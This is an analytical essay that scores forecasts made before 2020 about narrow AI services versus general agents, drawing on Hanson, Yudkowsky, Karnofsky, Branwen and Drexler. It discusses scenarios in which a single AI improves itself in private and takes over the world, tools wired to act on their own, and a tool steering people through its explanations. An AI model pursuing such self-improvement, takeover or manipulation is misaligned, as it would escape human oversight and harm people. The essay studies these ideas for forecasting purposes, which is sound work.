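# Did AI develop as narrow specialized services? The track record of forecasts made before 2020

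## What was predicted, and how an old forecast can be scored

Between 2008 and 2019, the economist Robin Hanson, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, each published a version of the forecast that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive as many limited tools or services rather than a few general systems. Since then, a handful of companies have released single AI models that translate, write software, summarize contracts and tutor children. These models do not by themselves refute the forecasts, because each writer made several claims, and some have proved more accurate than others.

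### AI in the 2010s

AI in 2016 was a collection of separate systems. One program translated, another labelled photographs, another ranked search results, and AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played only Go. They were separate because of how engineers built them. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, gives the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-ins, labels each one as fraudulent or honest, and adjusts a model's parameters until its output fits the labels. The resulting model can detect fraudulent log-ins but can't translate, because translation needs different data and a different measure of success.

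The method worked, and results were improving fast. On a well-known image-recognition contest, the best error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. The Council judged that attempts to make such systems general had made little progress over many decades. It was therefore natural to predict that AI would remain specialized. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), a Stanford study of AI's likely effects by 2030, found no "general purpose" AI in existence and said that each application took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". The chair of the study panel, the computer scientist Peter Stone, expected specialized applications to become more common and more useful by 2030, according to Robohub's *What artificial intelligence will look like in 2030*. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) quotes a forecast by Kevin Kelly,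 a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, that for the next ten years "99 percent of the artificial intelligence that you will interact with" would consist of very smart specialists.

The rival forecast at the time was that a single AI would become able to improve its own design, with each improvement making it better at finding the next, until it was far smarter than anything else around. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI at the Singularity Institute, defended this forecast in a long debate with Hanson that began in 2008. He expected the process to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", in a passage that the 2023 essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces ("FOOM" was the debaters' word for the sudden rise). The Council, which called the idea an "intelligence explosion", thought it far from certain and considered gradual improvement, continuing even past the human level, just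 as plausible.

These two pictures differ on how many systems there will be, how broad each one is, whether they act on their own, how fast they improve and who owns the best of them. One picture could turn out to be right about breadth and the other about speed. Events could also fit neither picture.

### Narrow and general, tool and agent

A narrow system is an AI system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general model is one trained model that performs many unrelated tasks. That is a much lower bar than the Council's "General AI", which meant a system at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Dividing AI into Narrow and General therefore left out general models. Someone who said in 2016 that General AI was decades away should not be scored as having denied that one model would soon write verse, translate German and debug code.

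A base model, or foundation model, is a general model that developers adapt to many uses through further training or instructions. A legal assistant and a mathematics tutor, for example, can look like two narrow systems to their customers but run on the same base model. Counting products therefore reveals little about how many systems they run on.

Drexler's term "AI service" means a bounded task that an AI system performs for a user or for another system. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described these as tasks that a system completes in bounded time with bounded resources. The definition doesn't specify what kind of system does the task, so either a general or a narrow model can provide a service.

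A tool works out and displays options for a person to act on, while an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investment, where a language model can describe strategies and an agent can go on to make the trades. The boundary is blurred, as Drexler conceded when an audience member asked at what point a service becomes an agent, but some systems are clearly tools and others are clearly agents.

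Whether a system is narrow or general is a separate question from whether it is a tool or an agent, though people often combine the two and picture the future as either narrow tools or general agents. Drexler's example of a general tool is a translation system that uses knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives to translate, but only turns one string of characters into another. A self-driving car is a narrow agent, because it plans and acts but only to drive.

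*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far a system acts without outside direction) and on generality.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as a web browser | 3 | 3 |

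The scores are the two researchers' own judgments, but small changes to them would not alter the pattern. The two narrowest systems act more independently than the chatbot does. The two language models are equally general but differ in autonomy, and much of that difference comes from outside the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one base model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and surroundings developers give it, and *How are AI agents used?* likewise traces autonomy to how a system is configured. Because the same model can be a tool in one product and an agent in another, a forecast that AI will work as a tool needs to be checked against systems in use.

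Generality also comes in degrees. An earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues had only two levels, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected and proposed a graded scale, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the disagreement. Two levels are enough for most of the old forecasts, because the difference in generality between a Go program and a model that drafts contracts is clear.

### What happened, in four dates

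- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that it had trained only to predict the next word in text from the web. GPT-2 could translate, summarize and answer questions a little, mostly badly, though nobody had trained it for those tasks.
- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A user could set it a new task by describing the task in plain words or by typing in a few examples.
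- November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a general model behind a chat window, to the public.
- 2025 and 2026: Agents came into wide use. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code carry out many steps from a single request, and the software company Salesforce had set itself the goal of deploying a billion agents by the end of 2025.

### How to score a forecast

Most old forecasts are hard to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead and found little. The wording was often too vague, forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence, and there was usually no baseline for telling hard forecasts from easy ones. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check against measurements. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated,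 high-IQ machines" by 2000, because nobody had defined whether something like a chess program would count.

Much of what people wrote about narrow and general AI is closer to the second kind, so whoever scores it has to supply some of the rigor that the forecasters did not. The scoring should rest only on text from before 2020. That cut-off comes before GPT-3, and it also excludes later recollections, which are unreliable here. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which is based on a rereading of the whole debate, reports that the positions people remembered were not quite the ones the two men had taken.

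Each claim then needs to be worded so that it could have turned out false. "AI will be specialized" is too loose, because it holds as long as any specialized system, such as a spam filter, is still in use. A wording that could fail is "Broad ability will come from combining many narrower systems, because a single general system will meet diminishing returns."

The next step is to compare the claim with its rival and ask whose believer would have been more surprised by events. This test, from the same 2023 essay, is useful because almost any failed forecaster can insist that events have not refuted the forecast. Hanson, for example, thought well of Cyc, a hand-built database of facts about the world. A person who bet on Cyc in 2008 would have been much more surprised by the next fifteen years than a person who bet against it, even though Cyc still has customers and one can therefore insist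 that its approach has not been refuted.

In probability terms, the test is a likelihood ratio. Suppose one forecast gave an event a 90 percent chance and its rival gave it 30 percent. If the event happens, the odds on the first forecast relative to its rival triple. If both gave it 90 percent, the odds don't change, even though both forecasts were right. Forecasters seldom stated such numbers, so the ratio is usually a matter of judgment. A forecast can also beat its rival and still be wrong, so its wording must be checked against the facts as well.

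In 2014, Kelly compared AI to electricity and expected it to become a utility that people would draw on as needed, which is close to predicting that AI would be sold as a service. He was right, since OpenAI has sold access to its models over the internet since 2020 and its competitors do the same. But this does little to settle the dispute between many narrow services and one general system. Yudkowsky's forecast was about how fast capability would grow and how few hands it would be in, and it was compatible with companies renting out their AI in the meantime. The meaning of "service" has also shifted. A monthly subscription to one general model is a service in the commercial sense, but it isn't evidence that AI developed as specialized systems. A claim that could tell the two views apart is that people will use different systems for translation, programming and medical questions, each trained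 for its own job.

### Where scoring goes wrong

The easiest mistake in scoring old forecasts is to choose which predictions to count. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, while people who doubt it list a few blunders. Neither list settles the question. Even a long list can mislead if the grader is lenient. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 127 correct or nearly correct predictions out of 147, or 86 percent. Dan Luu, who graded a number of well-known futurists, went through the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7 percent. Choosing the documents in advance and scoring every checkable claim in them removes much of the freedom to select predictions, but graders can still be lenient.

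Generous scoring is most misleading when a forecast is vague. The architect Buckminster Fuller predicted an accounting system that would treat wealth as energy. Because Bitcoin takes energy to produce, admirers now say that he foresaw it. Luu listened to the interview in which Fuller described the system and found that Bitcoin does not come close to matching it. Forecasts made before 2020 that AI would be "modular" or have "general" abilities could be stretched in the same way.

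A subtler error is to score advice as if it were prediction. Events can refute the forecast that people will keep AI in an advisory role, but not the recommendation that they should, which may be wise even if everyone ignores it. Writers on AI often mix the two. In the 2018 talk, Drexler said "I would expect" about AI models that predict what people care about, and "I think we should" about paying more attention to the humans who wield AI. The wording doesn't always make clear which is meant. Drexler also said that high-level planning systems "would naturally be structured" to offer options to the people in charge, since those people would not want to give up their power. That sounds like design advice, but it is fair to score it as a forecast because it includes a reason why people will behave this way.

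The National Science and Technology Council separated its forecast from its policy recommendation more carefully than most. It forecast that General AI would not arrive for at least decades, and it recommended that worries about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It also argued that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not those worries were justified, so the recommendation could still hold if the forecast turns out wrong.

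### Five verdicts

Old forecasts have been graded on a scale before. Richard Albright had eight experts judge 100 technology predictions from the 1960s book *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale, with "Bingo" at the top, according to Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser wrote. For forecasts about narrow AI, the useful grades are held, held in part, failed, open, and too vague to score.

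A claim held if events match its wording on any reasonable reading. It gets credit over the rival view only if that view implied otherwise, so "AI will be sold as a service" can hold and still get almost no credit. A claim held in part if only some of what it asserts came true, or if it came true only in some fields. It failed if events contradict it. It is open if its date has not come or the evidence is not yet conclusive. The Council's 2016 letter called broad, human-level machine intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, and that forecast stays open until 2036 unless such machines come first.

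A forecast is too vague to score if reasonable readings of it give opposite answers, even if it includes a precise-looking number. Kelly predicted that specialists would make up 99 percent of the AI that people meet "directly or indirectly". That may well have been true in 2024 if we count every spam filter, fraud check and advertising auction that affected a person's day. But it was false if we measure the time people spent talking to an AI, because most of that time went to general models.

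## What Hanson and Karnofsky predicted, 2008 to 2019

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by describing an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that owns a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them to invest. He thought anyone who found the plan absurd should also doubt that a single AI could improve itself in private and then overtake the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts that followed, along with a transcript of a live debate from 2011 and several later summaries.

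### Many small innovations

Hanson thought the closest thing to a real UberTool was the laboratory of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation (page 10) is that good tools need more than a few key insights. They also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of people who make and use them.

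Yudkowsky drew a different lesson, arguing that Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the engineers who used them, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would improve its own ability to make improvements. Hanson replied by comparing minds to cities. Nobody expects a planner to discover a theory of cities so powerful that everyone moves to the city built on it, because cities work well through "getting lots of details right", and he thought minds did too (page 233). He also pointed to research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements and that widely useful ones are rare. An insight that improved thinking in general would be among the most widely useful, so he expected few of them.

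Small innovations keep rival projects at similar levels only if they spread. Hanson argued on page 339 that new technologies start out in many incompatible styles and then converge on one, as cars did after the steam-powered models. Once developers share a standard design, they can use one another's improvements, and anyone who sticks with a different one falls behind. Firms also learn about their rivals' work through leaks and copy the best of it.

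Yudkowsky thought that AIs would be too different internally to exchange what they had learned. If two AIs of different designs each learned what an apple is, they would in effect store the idea in different languages, and a new project would find it easier to learn everything again. AI at the time partly supported this view. Most projects wrote their own code and used little that other systems had learned, so on page 441 he compared them to species, which share genes only among themselves. Hanson replied that academic visionaries worked this way, but that commercial developers tried much harder to match standards and share sources.

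Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. A company can copy a rival's method, or it can load what the rival's system has learned into its own. Yudkowsky's apple example gives a reason to doubt that loading knowledge would work, but no reason to doubt that methods would spread.

On page 355, Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared knowledge, whose systems improve mainly by accumulating more of that knowledge. He thought the AI industry as a whole might then grow very quickly, but found it hard to imagine "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". This is the distributed-growth claim, that AI gains will come from many small innovations that spread between projects, so no single project runs far ahead. The claim is compatible with rapid change, and on page 354 Hanson took seriously the possibility that,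 sometime in the next century, the world economy would start growing a hundred to a thousand times faster than it does today.

Hanson also tested the rival view with some arithmetic. If researchers found twenty deep insights and each one doubled a system's power, together they would multiply it by 2^20, or about a million. He reckoned that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to taking over the world, so a million was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky's figures, on page 400, were much lower. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and then a further two to six orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred to a million) to reach advanced nanotechnology. If the two men were measuring the same thing, Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough for Yudkowsky's scenario, and much of their quarrel was about how much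 the AI would have to grow on its own.

Hanson also put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent (p. 26). If we take these as exactly 1 and 10 percent, the event would shift the odds between their views tenfold toward Yudkowsky, but if it never happened, they would shift toward Hanson by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. Years without such an event are therefore weak evidence for Hanson, and his claims about standards, sharing and leads are better tests.

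### Content, computing power and Cyc

The dispute about sharing rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson used "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" for its many small ones, such as facts, routines and strategies. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and in 2011 he guessed that researchers still lacked about ten major insights. Hanson wrote on page 498 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly" from vast content and computing power. He observed that most of AI's successes had come when cheaper hardware let people run old methods with more computing power. If that continued, a brilliant new design would give its inventor only a modest lead.

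Hanson admired Cyc, a project created by Douglas Lenat. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that improved some of its own rules and then stalled. He concluded that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people should enter everyday knowledge by hand until a program knows enough to learn by reading. Hanson found this reasonable. On page 227 he praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of Cyc's knowledge, and said that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he would expect serious AI projects to import that knowledge.

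Yudkowsky thought Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, while Cyc might be able to count and check some simple logic. Hanson answered that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

No leading AI system grew out of Cyc. OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 without its hand-coded facts.

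Hanson had hedged about Cyc, writing that its content "may or may not" get a community of sharing AI projects started. He was much more confident on page 341, where he wrote that creating human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". On its face, that rules out the way companies later built general models. But when Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a human baby gets raw data, Hanson replied that by content he meant anything that helps a system focus its attention well, and that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Text from the web is in some sense both raw data and human heritage, so a grader who reads only the post will judge the forecast more harshly than one who also reads the comments.

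### Lumpiness

Hanson later called much of this "lumpiness". Progress is lumpy if much of it comes from a few big advances, and smooth if it comes from many small ones. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he explained why the difference matters. He supposed that human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depended on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance of its arriving in the next year would be about 1 in 200. If it depended on many small steps, it would take two centuries, give or take perhaps 10 percent, and people would see it coming.

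His main evidence for smoothness was academic citations. The few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. He also recalled data on the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

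The locomotives are better evidence than the citations, because citations show only that other researchers mentioned an idea, which may have little to do with how much the idea improved a machine. Hanson noted that even mathematics, with its few powerful core results, has the same citation pattern as other fields. That could mean that mathematics is no lumpier than other fields, or that citations detect lumps poorly. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some more fundamental sense.

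Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning a single large advance, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He had argued elsewhere that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also told the interviewers that examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance would change his view of intelligence.

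Hanson extended the idea from innovations to tools. He said that in schools, firms and industries, most of the value lies in the many specific tools and little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most gains will be small, because most tools account for little of the value. He saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He suspected that people who expected a simple secret of intelligence were thinking of geniuses like the mathematician John von Neumann and assuming that only a few things about such a mind were better, when it could have been a hundred thousand.

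This was close to the mainstream view of AI at the time, including the 2016 Stanford study panel's. The panel, however, described how engineers built each application separately, while Hanson made a general claim about intelligence. In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), Hanson had already asked how lumpy services like Drexler's would be.

Hanson thought that a human brain holds many special-purpose modules and uses several of them for each task. This view doesn't amount to the specialization claim, which says that broad ability will come from combining many narrower systems. The modules are all parts of one brain, and a single trained model could have the same kind of internal structure. Smooth progress doesn't imply narrow products either, since engineers can put many small improvements into one general model.

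### A century or more

The interview is also the source for Hanson's long timeline. The interviewers, Asya Bergal and Robert Long, wrote in the summary at the top that he "thinks AI is probably at least a century, perhaps multiple centuries away". In the conversation, Long reminded Hanson that in 2012 he had inferred it would take at least a century, and maybe a great many, "at the current rates of progress", and asked whether this was still roughly his view. Hanson gave no date. He distinguished the average estimate from the chance of an early surprise, and he mentioned two centuries only as an example.

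When Bergal remarked that Hanson's estimate of "at least a century or maybe centuries" was longer than many researchers', Hanson defended his reasoning and did not revise the figure. Bergal (2019) reported the estimate in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that November and contrasted it with the 50 years that AI researchers gave. It is fair to hold Hanson to a century, as long as the condition about current rates of progress is stated too.

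Hanson asked experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, and projected from their answers. He trusted this more than asking them when human-level AI would arrive, because people who think about a distant subject in the abstract forget the obstacles. He also pointed out that survey answers were inconsistent, since researchers put the date when most people would lose their jobs perhaps twice as far off as the date when computers could do nearly everything.

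This is a good reason to distrust the 50-year answers, but it doesn't show that Hanson's method works. As he said, past experience is a guide only while researchers have similar problems, tools and incentives, and it stops being relevant "if the regime would change". The estimate also applied to AI built through ordinary research. In 2008 he had guessed that brain emulation would take two to six decades and come first.

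### Google Maps as a model for AI

Hanson was mainly concerned with how progress would spread, and Karnofsky with whether an advanced AI would act on its own at all. In May 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which hoped to create a "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals would be safe for humanity. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the Institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

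His counterexample was Google Maps, which he called far more intelligent than himself at planning routes. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the result can ignore it or change the settings. The program has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve.

Karnofsky then described a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given existing data. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects, and other options that scored well, while the agent carries out the action. Since only the last step differs, programmers who can separate the two steps can always choose to build the tool. He had given an even shorter version in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In that version, one line of code predicts the result of a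 hypothetical action, and another prints the prediction.

Karnofsky wrote that the tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI [artificial general intelligence] will work", because practically all software so far could run as a tool, and usually did, while software kept becoming intelligent in new areas. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspected, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

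Karnofsky used "ought" to say what people should expect, not to give advice, and he gave a factual reason for it. He argued that developers *can* run an advanced AI as a tool, and that they usually *will*. Only the second part is the tool claim, that advanced AI will by default work as a tool and not as an agent. The first part could be true even if agents were common. The tool claim does not require AI to be narrow, since Karnofsky had a general tool in mind.

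Tallinn had already pointed out the weakness in this idea in 2011, which is that somebody could connect the tool to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for an action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried about a person using it to gain power. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner manages to connect the car to it, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". That remark is more useful to a grader than the sentence about default pictures, because it is a prediction about how people will behave.

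By 2012 he had also heard the objection that teams would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He didn't deny that this could happen, but wrote that a programmer who did it would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was better security. He also accepted that people might gradually let a tool gather data without their approval, once tests had shown that this was safe. Loosening control slowly and after careful testing would therefore be consistent with his view, at least where the system only collects information.

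In the exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky doubted that a general AI could learn its abilities by trial and error, as a chess program might, because it would seem to need a perfect simulation of the entire real world to practice in. He expected that people would first have to understand general intelligence and write it down as an algorithm. Programmers who had done that would know which part of the program calculates and which part acts. If a system had instead learned its abilities in training, nobody could be sure that calculating and acting were separate steps.

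### The case for agents

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that Karnofsky had generalized from the small part of software that people see. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave the human out when human advice isn't worth the trouble of getting it, which Yudkowsky thought was usually the case. He added that AI researchers were generally more interested in building self-driving cars than another Google Maps.

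These examples seriously weaken Karnofsky's reason, which was a generalization about practically all software, but they weaken the forecast less. Reallocating memory doesn't need approval because it is routine and little can go wrong, but people might still want to approve the decisions of a far more capable system.

Yudkowsky's other main objection was that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. A chess computer can justify a recommended move only with a search tree of billions of positions, he argued, and people would have to place just as much trust in a tool that proposed a DNA sequence to cure cancer. Telling the tool to make its plans understandable creates other problems, because a program that chooses its explanations for their effect on people has begun to steer them. Widespread use of tools would not refute Yudkowsky, because he didn't say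 that tools were impossible.

One commenter on the *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* page made the economic argument more bluntly. The commenter listed self-driving cars, autopilots and guided missiles and wrote, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," predicting that people would hand over more and more to machines because machines are faster and better.

In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a full counter-forecast. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* predicted that AIs that only compute, and leave all the acting to humans, would be "less intelligent, efficient, and economically valuable" than agents. They would be less economically valuable because a system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower and needs someone's paid time, so customers will prefer one that finishes the job.

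The other half of Branwen's argument is about learning, and it contradicts Karnofsky more deeply. Branwen had in mind agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and developers reward the ones that turn out well. Such an agent can choose what to try next, see what happens and get better at learning itself. Branwen therefore expected acting to make a system smarter, whereas in Karnofsky's two programs all the intelligence is in the first step and acting adds none. One half of Branwen's argument could be right without the other. Agents might win customers because they are convenient, even if developers had produced most of their intelligence by training a model to predict text.

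### The claims to be scored

The table restates the forecasts so that events could prove them wrong. It leaves out Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many not-fully-general tools, because that could be true whether AI developed as a general model with many such tools inside it or as a collection of narrow models.

| Forecaster | Claim | Where it appears | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
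| Hanson | AI gains will come from many small innovations that spread between projects, so no single project runs far ahead | Hanson and Yudkowsky, pages 10, 355 and 496 | One project gains a large and lasting lead |
| Hanson | AI designs will converge on common standards, and projects will share improvements | Same book, pages 339 to 341 | Leading projects use unrelated designs and learn little from one another |
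| Hanson | Content and computing power will matter more than new architecture | Same book, pages 497 and 498 | A few new designs account for most of the progress |
| Hanson | Raw data and the right architecture will not be enough for human-level intelligence | Same book, page 341 | Developers reach that level by training on data that nobody has specially prepared |
| Hanson | If knowing a lot matters nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects will import Cyc's knowledge | Same book, page 227 | Broad knowledge proves vital and developers get it elsewhere |
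| Hanson | At current rates of progress, human-level AI is at least a century away | AI Impacts | Human-level AI arrives much sooner without a change in the rate of progress |
| Karnofsky | Advanced AI will by default work as a tool and not as an agent | *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* | Developers routinely release their most capable systems as agents |
| Karnofsky | Connecting a tool so that it acts by itself will be neither easy nor tempting | Karnofsky and Tallinn | Many ordinary users and companies do it with little effort |
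| Karnofsky | People will have to understand general intelligence before they can build it | Same exchange | Developers train general systems whose workings they don't understand |
| Branwen | Agents will be more useful than tools, and acting will make them more intelligent | *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | Customers prefer tools, or training through action adds little ability |

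## What Drexler predicted in 2019, and what his critics predicted

Karnofsky had asked whether an advanced AI would work as a tool or as an agent, but Drexler doubted that there would be a single advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, published his report *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019, under the same title as the 2018 talk. He wrote it between late 2016 and late 2018, largely in response to people who pictured superintelligence as a single agent with its own goals. The report has about 210 pages and forty numbered sections. Most of the section titles are full sentences that state his claims, such as "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

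Drexler used "AGI agent" to mean one opaque system that has general abilities, pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Many systems that plan and act fall outside that definition. In the talk, he said that "agents are great" and counted self-driving cars among them. He expected plenty of agents, each with a bounded job, so his claim differed from Karnofsky's claim about tools.

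### Automating AI research piece by piece

Section I.3 of the report contains an argument in three steps:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all AI research tasks, bit by bit.

The conclusion follows only if readers grant the first step, which Drexler introduces with "By hypothesis". His opponents did grant it, but like Yudkowsky they expected one machine to do the work by redesigning itself. Drexler replied in section 1 that AI research is a loose set of technical jobs, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires universal competence. If AI speeds up each job, the whole field improves faster and produces better tools for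 the next round, without any single system having to improve itself.

He had some early examples. By 2017, researchers had built AI systems that designed neural networks, the trainable programs behind most modern AI, and he said in the talk that these systems outperformed human designers. He also recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters, the settings researchers fix before training starts, would require human judgment. DeepMind then published a method that chose them better than people did.

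Drexler's research-automation claim was that AI would speed up its own development by automating research tasks, not through one agent rewriting itself. He gave no dates. He expected basic innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", while people's other work shifted from technical implementation to describing tasks and evaluating results (section 10.4). He saw "no obvious limits" to the pace (section 1.5), which left room for the speed that Yudkowsky expected. He also thought that automated research was compatible with either strong or weak centralization (section 34), so he was not making Hanson's distributed-growth claim.

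The three steps show that people can divide up the work of automating research, but not what kind of system will do each part. Drexler had "diverse, specialized AI tools" in mind (10.2). If one general model did most of the research tasks in turn, the claim about automating research could still hold, but the case for specialized systems would look weaker.

### General intelligence as a pool of services

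Drexler based his account of general intelligence on the idea that if every research task is a service, then developing a new service is a service too. In section 3.3 he defined general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A pool of services that can produce further services has that ability, even if no single service is general. When a customer wants something new, some services interpret the request and ask for clarification, others propose and build a design, and others test, monitor and upgrade the result. Drexler called the whole system "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), and said in the talk that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

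The model depends on separating two abilities that people call intelligence, learning quickly as a child does and solving hard problems as an expert does. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, the expert could still solve the problems. The human brain has both abilities, but software developers routinely separate them by training a system in one place and releasing a version that no longer learns. Drexler concluded that a superb translation service would not need to contain any machinery for improving itself.

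Section 39 explains how such a pool could behave like one system. If every possible task were laid out on a floor, with similar tasks close together, each service would cover a patch like a tile. A broad service would be a large tile, and a gap would be a task that no existing service can do. Neural networks already represent sentences, images and products as long lists of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. If developers represented tasks and services this way, a program could send each task to the nearest service. The online retailer Alibaba was using this kind of search to match billions of products and customers. When a task fell into a gap, a second layer of services would train a new system to fill it. The first customer would have to wait and pay for the training, but later ones would not.

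Drexler put no limit on how many tasks a single AI service could cover, so a general model that handles most tasks would count as one very broad service. His description of AI as a collection of services is therefore compatible with almost any outcome. His forecast that AI would stay specialized rests on his reasons for expecting each service to cover a fairly narrow range of tasks.

### The case for specialists

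Drexler's main reason for expecting specialized services, given in section 38, is an analogy with the human division of labor. A company employs different people for organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. They can learn their subjects at the same time, because a chemist needs to know little about finance. Drexler argued that machine learning has the same structure, so loosely related bodies of knowledge call for separate training. He thought merging the daily work of these departments would bring little benefit even if human limits did not apply. Someone still has to coordinate a chemical plant, but the coordinator needs only a small part of what the chemists and the accountants know.

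The analogy with companies is weaker than it looks, partly for reasons that Drexler gives elsewhere. People specialize largely because one person can learn only so much in a lifetime, and nobody can copy a chemist's knowledge into an accountant's head. In section 16, Drexler points out that neither limit applies to machines. Developers can use more computers to train one system faster, and then copy what it has learned by downloading it. The analogy could still hold if chemistry and accounting have too little in common for joint training to be worthwhile, but it takes experiments to settle that.

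Drexler wrote in section 38.5, "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He expected "diminishing returns" from trying to make one system generalize across all of human knowledge. This expectation is the basis of the specialization claim, that broad ability will come from combining many narrower systems.

Drexler found it "difficult to imagine" what generalization by a single system could mean on that scale. His difficulty was with the training objective. In the talk, he imagined a reinforcement learner meant to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what its reward would be. He saw these as a bunch of tasks, and did not think that training one system on everything was "a coherent idea". Section 17.4 adds that researchers were struggling to transfer what a system had learned even between similar games. The question about reward is a good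 objection to training one system on thousands of unrelated tasks by rewarding success at each, but a much weaker objection to an objective like predicting the next word, which covers chemistry and Greek because people have written about both.

Drexler made another, much more specific claim in section 39.2, where he thought it would be surprising if any single network architecture were "optimal" for proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. An architecture is the layout of a network before training. Developers can train one architecture separately for each job and get three narrow systems, so a shared architecture would count against this claim without showing that one trained model can do everything. A model that did all three jobs fairly well would not refute the claim, because Drexler wrote "optimal".

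Drexler also cited evidence from machine translation. Google had built a network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts", and the experts had specialized during training without being assigned specialties. He correctly took this as a sign that specialization is useful. But the experts were all parts of one network that Google had trained as a whole, so the example fits a general model with specialized parts just as well. Another Google system in the report showed that generality could have little disadvantage, at least within a small family of tasks. It translated between twelve pairs of languages with no more parameters than a model for a single pair, and came "reasonably close" to the best single-pair models.

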